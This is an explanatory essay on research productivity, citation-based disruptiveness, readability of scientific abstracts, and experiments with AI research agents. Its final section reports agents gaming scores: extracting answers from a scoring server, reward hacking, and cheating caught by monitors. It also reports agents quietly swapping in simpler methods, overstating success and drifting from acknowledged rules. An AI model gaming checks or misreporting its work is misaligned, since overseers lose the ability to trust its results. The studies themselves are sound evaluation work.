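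They also point out that firms have kept increasing their research budgets. If research productivity were falling by 8 to 10 percent a year, managers should have noticed and cut back. Bloom and colleagues plausibly answer that, for chips, demand grew so quickly that improvements were worth paying more for. It is less clear whether this answer works for companies in general.

If research has become more effective, its rising volume should have produced faster growth. Ando and colleagues think that it did not because new ideas now become obsolete sooner. They reach this conclusion partly by elimination:

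1. A firm should keep investing in research until the return from another dollar only just covers its cost.
2. Returns have at least doubled, so the cost must have risen too.
3. That cost depends on the price of research, interest rates and how quickly the results lose their value.
4. Interest rates and the after-tax price of research both fell.
5. So the results must be losing their value faster.

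Obsolescence often comes from competitors. VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program for personal computers, came out in 1979 and soon had more than 18 rivals. Lotus replaced it as the market leader after 1983. VisiCalc still worked as well as before, but much of the research behind it had lost its commercial value.

A firm that each year adds 10 units of useful knowledge and loses 10 percent of its stock will eventually have 100 units. If it loses 20 percent a year, it will have only 50, even though its researchers are just as productive. In a later version of the paper, Ando and colleagues conclude that faster obsolescence has slowed the build-up of R&D and reduced its contribution to productivity growth.

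An argument by elimination can fail if it overlooks an alternative explanation. Ando and colleagues checked two other explanations, the cost of adjusting research budgets and the bargaining power of large employers, and found little support for either. They also estimated obsolescence from how firms cut their own R&D when rivals spend more, and this estimate rose as well. But it relies on a model in which rivals' research matters because it makes products obsolete, so it is not a fully independent test.

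Another weakness of revenue as a measure of ideas is that it rises when a firm takes customers from a competitor, even if the firm's new product is only slightly better. Returns to individual firms could therefore rise while the economy gains little from each new idea.

### Topics that rise and fall

Economists have also studied their own discipline, where most results never become products. *The Life Cycle of Ideas* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) analysed the abstracts of more than 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020. A program grouped words that tend to appear together into 90 topics and estimated how much of each article belonged to each topic. For example, it assigned 37 percent of a 1988 article by Robert Lucas to "Economic Growth" and 3 percent to "Dynamic Stochastic Models".

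Aghion and colleagues then followed each topic's share of the literature. In 62 of the 90 topics, the share rose to a single peak and then declined. Five topics declined throughout, eight grew throughout, and most of the others recovered after a decline. New lasting combinations of topics appeared at a steady rate. They conclude that ideas eventually become harder to find within each topic, but not in economics as a whole.

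The first half of that conclusion goes beyond the evidence. A topic's share falls when other topics grow faster, even if researchers are still making discoveries in it at the same rate. The number of articles in a typical topic kept rising after its share peaked. Researchers may also leave a topic because fashions change or they have answered its main questions.

The number of articles grew by 3.2 percent a year and the number of authors by 4.7 percent, so there were only a little over a third as many articles per author in 2020 as in 1950. Aghion and colleagues attribute the gap to authors publishing more of their work in journals outside the sample, and show that total output per author rose. This explains the gap reasonably well, but it does not measure how much work went into each article.

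More articles do not necessarily mean more ideas, since universities reward people for publishing. Aghion and colleagues checked several signs of quality, including citations and the variety of topics each article drew on, and found no decline as topics aged. This makes it less likely that the additional articles have little new in them. But citations also increase when more articles are published.

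### The dispute over disruptive papers

Another way to judge papers is to look at what later authors cite. If a paper makes earlier work unnecessary, people should cite it without citing the work it built on. The CD index, which places papers on a scale from consolidating to disruptive, uses this idea:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The letters stand for numbers of later papers, usually those published within five years:

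- F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

Suppose there are ten such later papers, of which five cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its references, and three cite only its references. The index is (5 − 2) / 10 = 0.3. It would be 1 if all ten cited only the new paper, and −1 if all ten cited both.

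The formula has no term for effort, so it does not directly measure how much effort each discovery takes. The average can also fall because researchers publish more minor papers, even if major ones appear as often as before.

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average index had fallen steeply over several decades, based on almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Many people took the result as a sign that science was slowing down. After both sides had set out their arguments in preprints, *Nature* published a critique by Vincent Holst and colleagues on 12 August 2026, with a reply from the original authors.

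### Papers recorded with no references

The critique began when Holst, Algaba and colleagues discovered that a bug in the plotting software had dropped the highest values from two charts in the 2023 study. Their paper, *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), reports that the charts left out 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents that scored exactly 1, although the calculations still included them.

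Most of these records seem to have scored 1 because the database listed no references for them. If a paper has no listed references, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so B and R are both zero. The formula becomes F / F, which is 1 as long as the paper has at least one citation. In the example above, suppose the database had lost the paper's reference list. All seven papers that cite it would count towards F, the other three would drop out, and its score would rise from 0.3 to 1.

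Holst and colleagues took random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that scored 1 and had no recorded references. They checked the original documents and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. Records with missing references are more common for older work because databases have improved, so better record-keeping alone would lower the average score over time. When they removed everything that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

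Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that a decline remains without these records. They excluded every paper with no references from SciSciNet, the database Holst and colleagues had used to check papers, and found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. This drop was slightly larger than the shift towards citing older work over the same period, and about half as large as the growth in team size.

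They also ran the critics' statistical model, which accounts separately for records with no references. The index still fell by 0.082 for papers, close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131), and by 0.155 for patents. Holst and colleagues had judged from a graph that the model removed the decline for papers, although their table showed a statistically significant one. With millions of papers, even a tiny change would be significant, so the size of the decline is a better argument than its statistical significance.

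Park and colleagues found another problem with the sample of 100 papers, which came from SciSciNet. In that database, 23 percent of papers score 1, compared with about 4 percent in Web of Science, the main source for the 2023 study. Of the 100 papers, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had the correct references for 45 of them. The 2023 study had excluded the other three. The sample is therefore better evidence about SciSciNet than about the 2023 study. This defence does not apply to the patents, because Holst and colleagues took them from the same source as the 2023 study.

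Removing every record that scores 1 is also too strict, because some of those scores are genuine. Park and colleagues point out that several founding patents in biotechnology cited no earlier patents because they were so new. The fairest test removes only records with no references. Scores for papers still decline on that test, though probably by less than the 2023 study reported.

### Random citations and longer reference lists

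The two groups also disagree about a simulation. Holst and colleagues examined networks in which a program had randomly shuffled the citations but kept each paper's number of references and citations the same. The average index fell in the shuffled networks almost exactly as it did in the real one, so they concluded that the decline did not depend on which papers researchers chose to cite.

Park and colleagues responded that shuffling leaves R almost unchanged, so the two lines were bound to look alike. They switched to a version of the index without R and found that it fell in the real network but stayed flat in the shuffled ones. This comparison is less persuasive than it looks, because this version would have stayed flat in the shuffled networks whatever had happened to citation habits. In a shuffled network, a paper that cites another hardly ever cites the other's references too, so B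 is close to zero and the index is always close to 1.

The physicist Alexander Petersen and colleagues have argued that citation inflation distorts the index even when the records are perfect. Researchers now publish more papers and give each one a longer reference list. When a paper has more references, later papers are more likely to cite at least one of them, which increases R. If R in the earlier example rose from 3 to 13, the index would fall from 0.3 to 3 / 20 = 0.15, even though the same seven papers cited the new one in the same way. Later papers with longer reference lists are also more likely to cite both the new paper and something it built on, which moves them from F to B.

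In their statistical model, Park and colleagues adjusted for the number of references and the decline remained, so citation inflation is unlikely to explain all of it. But the model assumes that each extra reference changes the index by the same amount, whereas in the index's formula the effect depends on how large F, B and R already are. Longer reference lists could therefore still explain some of the remaining decline.

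## Whether scientific papers are harder to read

Part of the argument that science is getting harder is that new contributions are becoming more difficult to understand. That could be true even if discoveries took no more effort than before. Researchers have mostly tested the narrower claim that papers have become harder to read. They have done so by scoring the readability of abstracts, the short summaries at the start of papers. Databases hold millions of abstracts, and a program can score them all the same way.

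### The Flesch formula

The most familiar score is Flesch Reading Ease, which dates from 1948:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means an easier text. A text for 10-year-olds should score about 100, and one for college graduates between 0 and 30. Very dense texts score below zero.

A typical abstract has about 23 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word, which gives it a Flesch Reading Ease score of 31.2 (206.8 − 23.3 − 152.3). This matches the average for arXiv abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in *Exploring the Change in Scientific Readability Following the Release of ChatGPT* (Alsudais, 2025).

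Small changes in word length have a large effect on the readability score. Adding a tenth of a syllable to the average word lowers the score by 8.5 points, while adding one word to every sentence lowers it by about 1. In a 200-word abstract, replacing ten words with synonyms two syllables longer, such as "utilize" for "use", would be enough to lower the score by 8.5 points.

### Abstracts from 1881 to 2015

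*The growing inaccessibility of science* (Hayes, 1992) was an early attempt to measure the trend. Hayes compared the words in scientific journals with those in newspapers and found that journals such as *Nature* and *Science* had moved towards rarer words during the twentieth century. His sample was small, and later researchers treated the result as tentative.

In *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time* (2017), Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues scored a much larger sample of 709,577 abstracts, published between 1881 and 2015 in 123 highly cited journals, mostly in biology and medicine. They used the Flesch score and the New Dale–Chall score, which depends on sentence length and the percentage of words missing from a list of about 3,000 common ones. Readability fell on both measures. The average journal lost about two Flesch points per decade, and only two of the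 123 clearly became easier to read.

The share of abstracts scoring below zero, which is beyond the level of a college graduate, rose from 14 percent in 1960 to 22 percent in 2015. An earlier draft put the 2015 figure at more than a quarter because a typing error in the code had lowered a typical score by about two points. Many abstracts must score close to zero for two points to matter that much, so the average is a steadier guide than the share below zero.

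Growing teams seem to explain little of the yearly decline in the readability of abstracts. Papers with more authors had less readable abstracts, but the decline barely shrank when Plavén-Sigray and colleagues accounted for the number of authors.

The researchers found more support for a second explanation, the spread of general scientific jargon. They collected the most frequent words in 12,000 abstracts, left out common English words, and removed by hand any that belonged to a particular subject, such as "hepatitis". This left 2,138 words that scientists use in any field, including "novel", "moreover" and "furthermore". The share of these words in abstracts grew steadily.

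The growth of knowledge alone does not easily explain the decline in readability. As knowledge grows, papers may need more technical terms, but they do not need more uses of "furthermore". It is unclear how much of the decline comes from jargon, though, and the list also includes words with technical meanings, such as "endogenous". The 12,000 abstracts used for the list date from the 1960s or later, so it would miss jargon that had died out by then, which probably exaggerates the rise in jargon in the earlier decades.

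Abstracts are also harder to read than the papers they summarise. Plavén-Sigray and colleagues compared the two in 143,957 articles from six other journals and found a correlation of 0.6, so papers with difficult abstracts were usually difficult themselves. But these journals were too new to show whether full papers had become harder over the decades. *Readability of the 100 Most-Cited Neuroimaging Papers Assessed by Common Readability Formulae* found no effect of publication year, though 100 papers are too few to reveal a slow trend.

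Some fields and measures show the opposite trend. Neubauer, Bartz-Schmidt and Gelisken scored 198,201 abstracts about eye medicine for readability and found a slight improvement between 2000 and 2023 (*A Structural Shift in the Readability of Ophthalmology Abstracts in Late 2023*, 2026). The improvement came from abstracts with headings such as "Methods" and "Results", while those without headings became harder to read.

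Springer Nature's *The myth of the ‘unreadable’ humanities and social sciences* covers about 88 million abstracts going back to 1800. The abstracts have become simpler over the long run on a score that combines sentence length and word length, but their vocabulary has become more specialised and they pack more content words into each sentence. Whether abstracts have become harder to read therefore depends partly on the measure and the starting year. The growth of specialised vocabulary is the more consistent finding, as one would expect if fields are becoming narrower.

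### Longer words after ChatGPT

The arXiv abstracts that Alsudais studied had been getting slightly harder to read since 2010. The change sped up in 2023 and again in the first months of 2024, when the average readability score reached 25.8. About 13 extra syllables in a 200-word abstract are enough to lower its score from 31.2 to 25.8.

To hold the subject constant, Alsudais also compared successive versions of the same papers. In three samples of papers revised after ChatGPT came out, the average score fell by 3 to 7 percent from the old version to the new one. In three samples of earlier revisions, it fell by less than 3 percent. Only one of the later samples showed a statistically clear fall, so this is weak evidence on its own.

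Later data show a similar break. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, analyzed 638,937 abstracts in AI, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine up to April 2026. They estimated the school grade a reader needs, using a measure related to the Flesch score, and fitted each field with a trend line whose slope could change in November 2022. After that date, the required grade rose faster in every field, by an extra half a grade per year in AI and quantitative biology and by an extra 0.17 in medicine. Most of the change came from longer words.

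In eye medicine, readability scores had been slowly improving until October 2023, when they began to fall by about 2.7 points a year. That is more than ten times as fast as the long decline that Plavén-Sigray and colleagues had measured. Neubauer and colleagues found the same reversal among 6,418 authors who published both before and after that date, so an influx of new authors cannot explain it. Scores fell about three times as fast when the first author worked in a country where English is not the main language. These authors have the most to gain from AI editing, so it is a likely cause, but the data don't show who used a language model.

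Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, tested the cause more directly. They took 3,000 paragraphs from 2022 papers on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. They had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, improve each paragraph with prompts that colleagues and students said they used on their own writing. The edited paragraphs had longer words, more complex syntax and a less varied vocabulary.

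Many of the same differences appeared between 20,259 real papers from 2020 to 2022 and 17,501 from after ChatGPT's release. For example, "utilize" became more common and "use" less common. AI editing therefore probably caused much of the change in wording.

The evidence on sentence structure is less consistent. Miletić and Falk found more adverbial clauses, such as those beginning with "because" or "although", but Hubarava and Ineichen found that sentences had fewer layers of nested phrases and clauses.

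### What the scores miss

Miletić and Falk showed 20 researchers in the field 200 pairs of original and edited paragraphs. On average, the researchers found the edited versions clearer. The preference was modest, at 0.44 on a scale that runs up to 2, and they preferred the original in a substantial share of cases. The test also favoured editing somewhat, because several prompts had asked for clearer text and the pairs came from those that editing had changed most. Still, the longer words in the edited paragraphs do not seem to have made them harder for these researchers to understand.

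Readability formulas are also poor predictors of what general readers find easy. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none. The Flesch score's correlation with the ratings was 0.29, and that of the best formula, a version of Dale–Chall, was 0.37. Five language models that rated the same summaries did better, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.56.

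Most readability formulas rated one of the summaries, about acute respiratory distress syndrome, as college level or harder, partly because of long words like those in the syndrome's name. Readers gave it 4.05 out of 5 for ease, probably because it explained that the syndrome is "a very serious lung disease". A formula counts the syllables in a technical term whether or not the text explains it.

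Readability formulas can also make a difficult idea look simple. The sentence "Let G be a group and let H be a normal subgroup of G" has 14 words and 16 syllables, which gives it a Flesch score of about 96, close to the level of a 10-year-old. Someone who has not studied algebra will know every word and still not understand it. Mathematics had the highest average Flesch score of the eight arXiv categories in 2022, 2023 and 2024, although few outsiders would call it the easiest to follow.

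Readability formulas don't account for what specialists already know. A biochemist reads "electrophoresis" faster than a plain description of the method, even though the description would score better. Papers can also improve in ways the formulas miss. According to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026), machine learning abstracts score as harder to read than they used to, but some measures of writing style have improved.

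With hundreds of thousands of abstracts, errors in individual scores could cancel out and leave a reliable trend, but not if the source of error grows over time. When authors switch from "use" to "utilize", the average score falls even though the ideas are no harder. The sharp drop since 2022 therefore mostly reflects editing habits and is very weak evidence that science itself has become harder to understand. The slower decline before 2015 is harder to dismiss, because technical vocabulary was growing as well as jargon.

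### Testing readers instead

A more direct method is to give people different versions of a text and ask questions about it. This can show how much of the difficulty comes from the wording, but not whether papers have changed over the decades. In 1994 James Hartley found that academics understood abstracts better after he rewrote them to be more readable, so wording can be an obstacle even for trained readers.

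Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google ran a much larger test in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025). They had the Gemini model simplify 31 passages while keeping as much of the information as possible. They then randomly assigned 4,563 people with no educational background in the subject to read the originals, the simplified versions or both. Each passage had two multiple-choice questions with five options each.

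Readers of the originals answered 44.3 percent of the questions correctly, and readers of the simplified versions 48.2 percent. The gain was much larger for passages from biomedical papers, at 14.6 percentage points, so dense wording was part of what kept outsiders from understanding those papers. But across all subjects, readers of the simplified versions still got more than half the answers wrong. Some may have been careless because they were taking an online survey, but others probably lacked knowledge that simpler wording could not supply.

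Language models do not always simplify when they summarise. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that the models' very short summaries of papers scored as harder to read than both researchers' summaries and the original abstracts. Such scores are unreliable for very short texts, where one long term can change the result.

Models do better with detailed instructions. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) used a long prompt based on the guidelines of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Thirteen assessors, who did not know who had written each summary, gave ChatGPT's summaries a median of 10 out of 10 for readability and the published human ones 8. Both had a median Flesch score of 43, so the formula again did not reflect a difference that readers noticed.

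A summary that seems clear may still leave readers with a poorer understanding. In a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues, readers rated AI-written and human-written summaries about equally but understood the human-written ones better. This weakens any conclusion based only on ratings, including any drawn from the experts' preference for AI-edited paragraphs.

In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) found that people answered more comprehension questions correctly when they used AI than when they read expert-written summaries. Fifty people without medical training each read three Cochrane summaries written by experts. Then, for three other reviews, they asked a chatbot at least three questions before reading a summary it had tailored to their interests. The conversation may have helped as much as the summary did, and practice could also have played a part because everyone read the expert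 summaries first.

Chan and colleagues also found that personalising a summary can introduce false claims or reinforce what a reader already believes. People who need the summary because they cannot follow the paper would find it hard to notice either problem.

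## Controlled tests of AI agents as researchers

The claim that AI systems will become formidable researchers is easier to test than the claim that science is getting harder, because experimenters can give an agent a project and examine what it produces. Agents' performance depends heavily on the kind of project.

AI agents now beat human researchers on some automatically scored tasks, but most of their open-ended research projects have failed. In a scored task, such as making software run faster, a program can immediately measure whether an attempt is better than the last. In open-ended research, the researcher also has to work out the question, the method and the standard of success. For example, someone studying why a model behaves oddly after training must first decide what evidence would answer the question, and no program can reliably grade that decision.

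### Improving a score overnight

Agents usually approach a scored task by repeating four steps:

1. Propose a change to the current best version.
2. Run the changed version.
3. Score the result.
4. Keep the change if the score improved, and otherwise discard it.

The loop works even if the agent cannot explain why a change helped. It also works if most changes fail, as long as each attempt uses few resources.

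In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small version of this loop. Karpathy (2026) describes an agent that edits the code for training a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether it improved, and keeps or discards the edit. Five-minute runs allow at most 12 experiments an hour, or nearly 100 in a night. People supply the working code, the measure of success, the time limit and a file of written instructions. *Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports that agents made 110 changes to Karpathy's code in 12 hours and reduced the model's prediction errors without slowing its training.

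According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy thinks agents can improve any measure in this way if it is reasonably efficient to evaluate. If it is not, he suggests a more efficient stand-in, such as a smaller network. Stand-ins make the loop usable on more problems, but an improvement on a small network may disappear on a large one.

### Agents that rewrite agents

The program that surrounds a language model and makes it an agent is also code, so a loop can improve it too. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) describes a system with one loop inside another. The inner loop adjusts a network's training settings, and the outer loop reads the inner loop's code and rewrites its search method.

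*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that the company Weco AI ran with a system named AIDE². In the inner loop, a research agent works on a set of AI engineering tasks, each with a fixed budget in dollars, and tries to raise a score that it can see. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first one's code. The system accepts the new version only if its average score rises on data that the inner agent never sees. Because the budget is fixed, a better score has to come from better searching.

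Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by Weco's own commercial agent, which people had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites. In the main run, the first two improvements came within six proposals, while the other five took 79 more. The easiest improvements may have come first, though seven are too few to establish a trend.

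Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used in the selection. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four. One benchmark, improving a weather-forecasting model, was unlike any of the original tasks, but it was a single problem with three attempts. An earlier version of the agent did better than the final one on two of the benchmarks.

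The new agents also did less reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. On a separate set of programming tasks, the rate fell from 55 percent for the first agent to 32 percent, compared with 39 percent for the human-built agent.

People supplied the starting agent, the tasks, the budgets, the rule for accepting a rewrite, and the outer agent, which humans at Weco had built. When Srikanth and colleagues used one of the discovered agents as the outer agent instead, it kept finding improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was better at finding them than Weco's agent.

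This gap matters because they present self-improvement as a way to counter the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured. If each new agent were better at improving agents, the gains could compound. So far, the experiment shows that a loop can produce a better research agent, which is useful but could still have diminishing returns. The run also changed only the program around the language model, not the model itself.

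### Nine agents and an alignment problem

Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers worked on a problem closer to ordinary research: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker model. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Its score is the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

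The ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that reaches 75 percent has a PGR of 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, two of Wen, Qiu and colleagues set a human baseline by tuning four existing methods for seven days, reaching a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing code and posting their findings to a forum. They reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

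The margin is large, but the people and the agents had different tasks. The people tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit unlimited attempts for scoring. The agents spent 800 hours in total, compared with roughly 110 for two people working eight-hour days.

People had chosen the problem, the score, the models and the data, and had given the agents working versions of the older methods. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as looking inside the model or reweighting its training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered nearly three times as much of the gap as the people had. More detailed guidance did not help. Requiring the agents to follow a fixed workflow, with a written plan before any code, made the results worse because they could no longer test an idea with little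 effort before committing to it.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method, developed on chat data, reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. They tested only one idea this way and may have adapted it poorly. Still, agents that optimize a score on particular models and datasets tend to find tricks specific to them.

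The agents also found ways around the problem. In the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. In the coding task, where the model had to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead. Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks, but they caught and disqualified the entries.

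As agents reduce the effort each attempt takes, checking may take up a larger share of the total effort. Anthropic suggests that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. In this experiment, though, Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent devising their own.

### A later test with ten problems

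Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, repeated the approach on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that improved several benchmarks at once without damaging the model's general abilities. The agents' best methods closed between 26 percent (for flattery) and 96 percent (for reward hacking) of the gap between the original model's scores and the best possible scores.

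In all ten cases, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests still worked on larger models. This is better evidence that such methods can transfer than the April experiment provided, although even the larger models were small by current standards.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after six hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. But the participants could not revise their ideas after seeing test results, whereas the agents tried well over 100 methods for most of the problems. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing or building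 the benchmarks and agents searching for methods.

The agents also worked under more safeguards this time. Before each training run, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it could not change the paper after seeing the result. Another model compared the paper with the code. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 records of the agents' work and excluded those attempts.

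### Papers written by AI systems

A complete paper is harder to assess than a score, but several developers of AI scientist systems have sought outside judgement of their work through peer review.

The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and several universities, takes a broad theme, generates ideas, discards those too similar to published work, writes and runs experiment code, and drafts a paper. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report submitting three of the system's manuscripts to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2025. The organisers had agreed to the test, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones. One manuscript scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. Yamada and colleagues then withdrew it, as they had planned.

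This was the first time a fully AI-generated paper had passed peer review, but the standard was low. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. If the three manuscripts had been average submissions, about two would have passed. The researchers judged that only one was good enough for the workshop and none for the main conference.

People picked the most promising outputs at each stage, checking that ideas suited the theme and that the code ran, but they did not edit the manuscripts. The system would have produced the same papers without this selection, along with many others. The experiment therefore shows that the system can write an acceptable workshop paper, but not how often it does so.

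Yamada and colleagues also built an automated reviewer and found that it gave higher scores to papers produced with newer language models. On conference papers from 2025, its decisions were about as accurate overall as those of human reviewers in an earlier experiment. But it accepted 52 percent of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17 percent for the human reviewers. Its scores are therefore better evidence that the papers are improving than that they meet any particular standard.

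Human peer review is not very reliable either. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and report only the successes. Kirgis and colleagues mention that the main programme of a language-research conference accepted a paper produced by a system named Zochi in 2025. People helped prepare the manuscript.

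### Four attempts and six kinds of failure

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) reported their failures as well as their success. Their system had six agents, one for each stage from generating ideas to outlining the paper, and a separate coding agent that ran the experiments. It generated ideas by combining pairs of published papers. Trehan and Chopra asked researchers who had written the original papers which ideas seemed good and feasible, then picked four.

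Three projects failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the experiments. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. Three AI reviewers and one human expert assessed it, and most rated it a borderline acceptance.

Trehan and Chopra describe six kinds of failure:

- *Habits from training data.* The coding agent kept using outdated commands and popular software libraries after it had received instructions to use others.
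- *Drift from the plan.* When a complex method ran slowly, the agent replaced it with a simpler one, which meant it was no longer testing the original idea.
- *Loss of memory.* Over long projects, the agents forgot earlier decisions and set up later experiments differently.
- *Overexcitement.* They announced success despite obvious problems, such as a comparison method that scored less than a tenth of its published result.
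- *Too little knowledge of the field.* The agents lacked some of the domain expertise that their projects called for.
- *Weak scientific taste.* They designed experiments that could not properly answer the question.

Better software might fix some of these problems. Trehan and Chopra reduced the memory failures by having the coding agent keep a log and a file of settings, although the growing number of files became hard to manage. Research taste is harder to supply this way. People also did more than the label "autonomous" implies. They ended most of the failed experiments and helped tone down overoptimistic claims in the paper.

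Both papers that passed review in these two studies reported negative results. An agent whose idea has failed can write up the failure without needing a better idea. But such a paper is informative only if its experiments could have detected a real effect, and agents have often been poor at designing such experiments.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues tried to avoid the weaknesses of both automatic scores and ordinary peer review. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the main question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the same question, then grade the result as if they were reviewing for a conference.

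The tests used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One was about how the traits and characters that a language model can adopt are organised and how developers can control them. The other was an attempt to build a detector that warns when the kind of data given to a certain type of model changes. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on it, powerful processors for experiments, and six days to work, including a one-day extension.

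The agents completed all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete papers. People fixed one software bug and asked for a more readable draft, but did not help with the research. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, but found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

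The logs showed Kirgis and colleagues what had gone wrong afterwards. They identified five failures:

- *Judgement.* The agents did not recognise what a publishable answer would require. They rejected promising ideas after tests on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, then presented these negative findings as substantial.
- *Creative problem solving.* When reviewers criticised an experiment, the agents added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of designing a better experiment.
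- *Backtracking.* One agent discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it set out to argue that no detector of the required kind could work, and it never started again.
- *Awareness of resources.* Both agents left more than half of their language-model budget unspent. One announced that it had finished seven hours before the deadline, although its own reviewer had just rejected the paper.
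- *Following instructions.* The agents gradually ignored rules they had acknowledged at the start. One planned 42 hours of exploration and chose its approach after five. Both papers exceeded the page limit.

The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews contained many of the objections that the human authors later raised, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents treated all of them as similarly important. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use such reviews to train better research agents. That would require reviewers that can recognise good work, which this experiment could not test because both papers were bad.

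To test whether the surrounding software had held the agents back, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the model developer's own agent software. The new agent found a more realistic dataset but made most of the same mistakes. It managed its budget differently but no better, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. The failures were clear enough that neither bias is likely to explain the rejections. Bias could more easily have affected the interpretation of the logs, and the co-authors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on one line of thought. The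 task may also have encouraged negative results, because the agents had to deliver a paper even if they had nothing worth publishing.

### Rediscovering an unseen method

The research group Epoch AI built InnovationEval, a scored test of whether an agent can invent a machine learning technique as good as one people recently invented. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results.

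Epoch chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes, as the human method because the paper describing it was too recent to be in the training data of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each agent received 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. The test measures the share of SDPO's gain over the existing method that the agent achieves. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent whose method scored 51.5 would have achieved 15 percent.

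Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of time and counted only the legitimate part of the improvement, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

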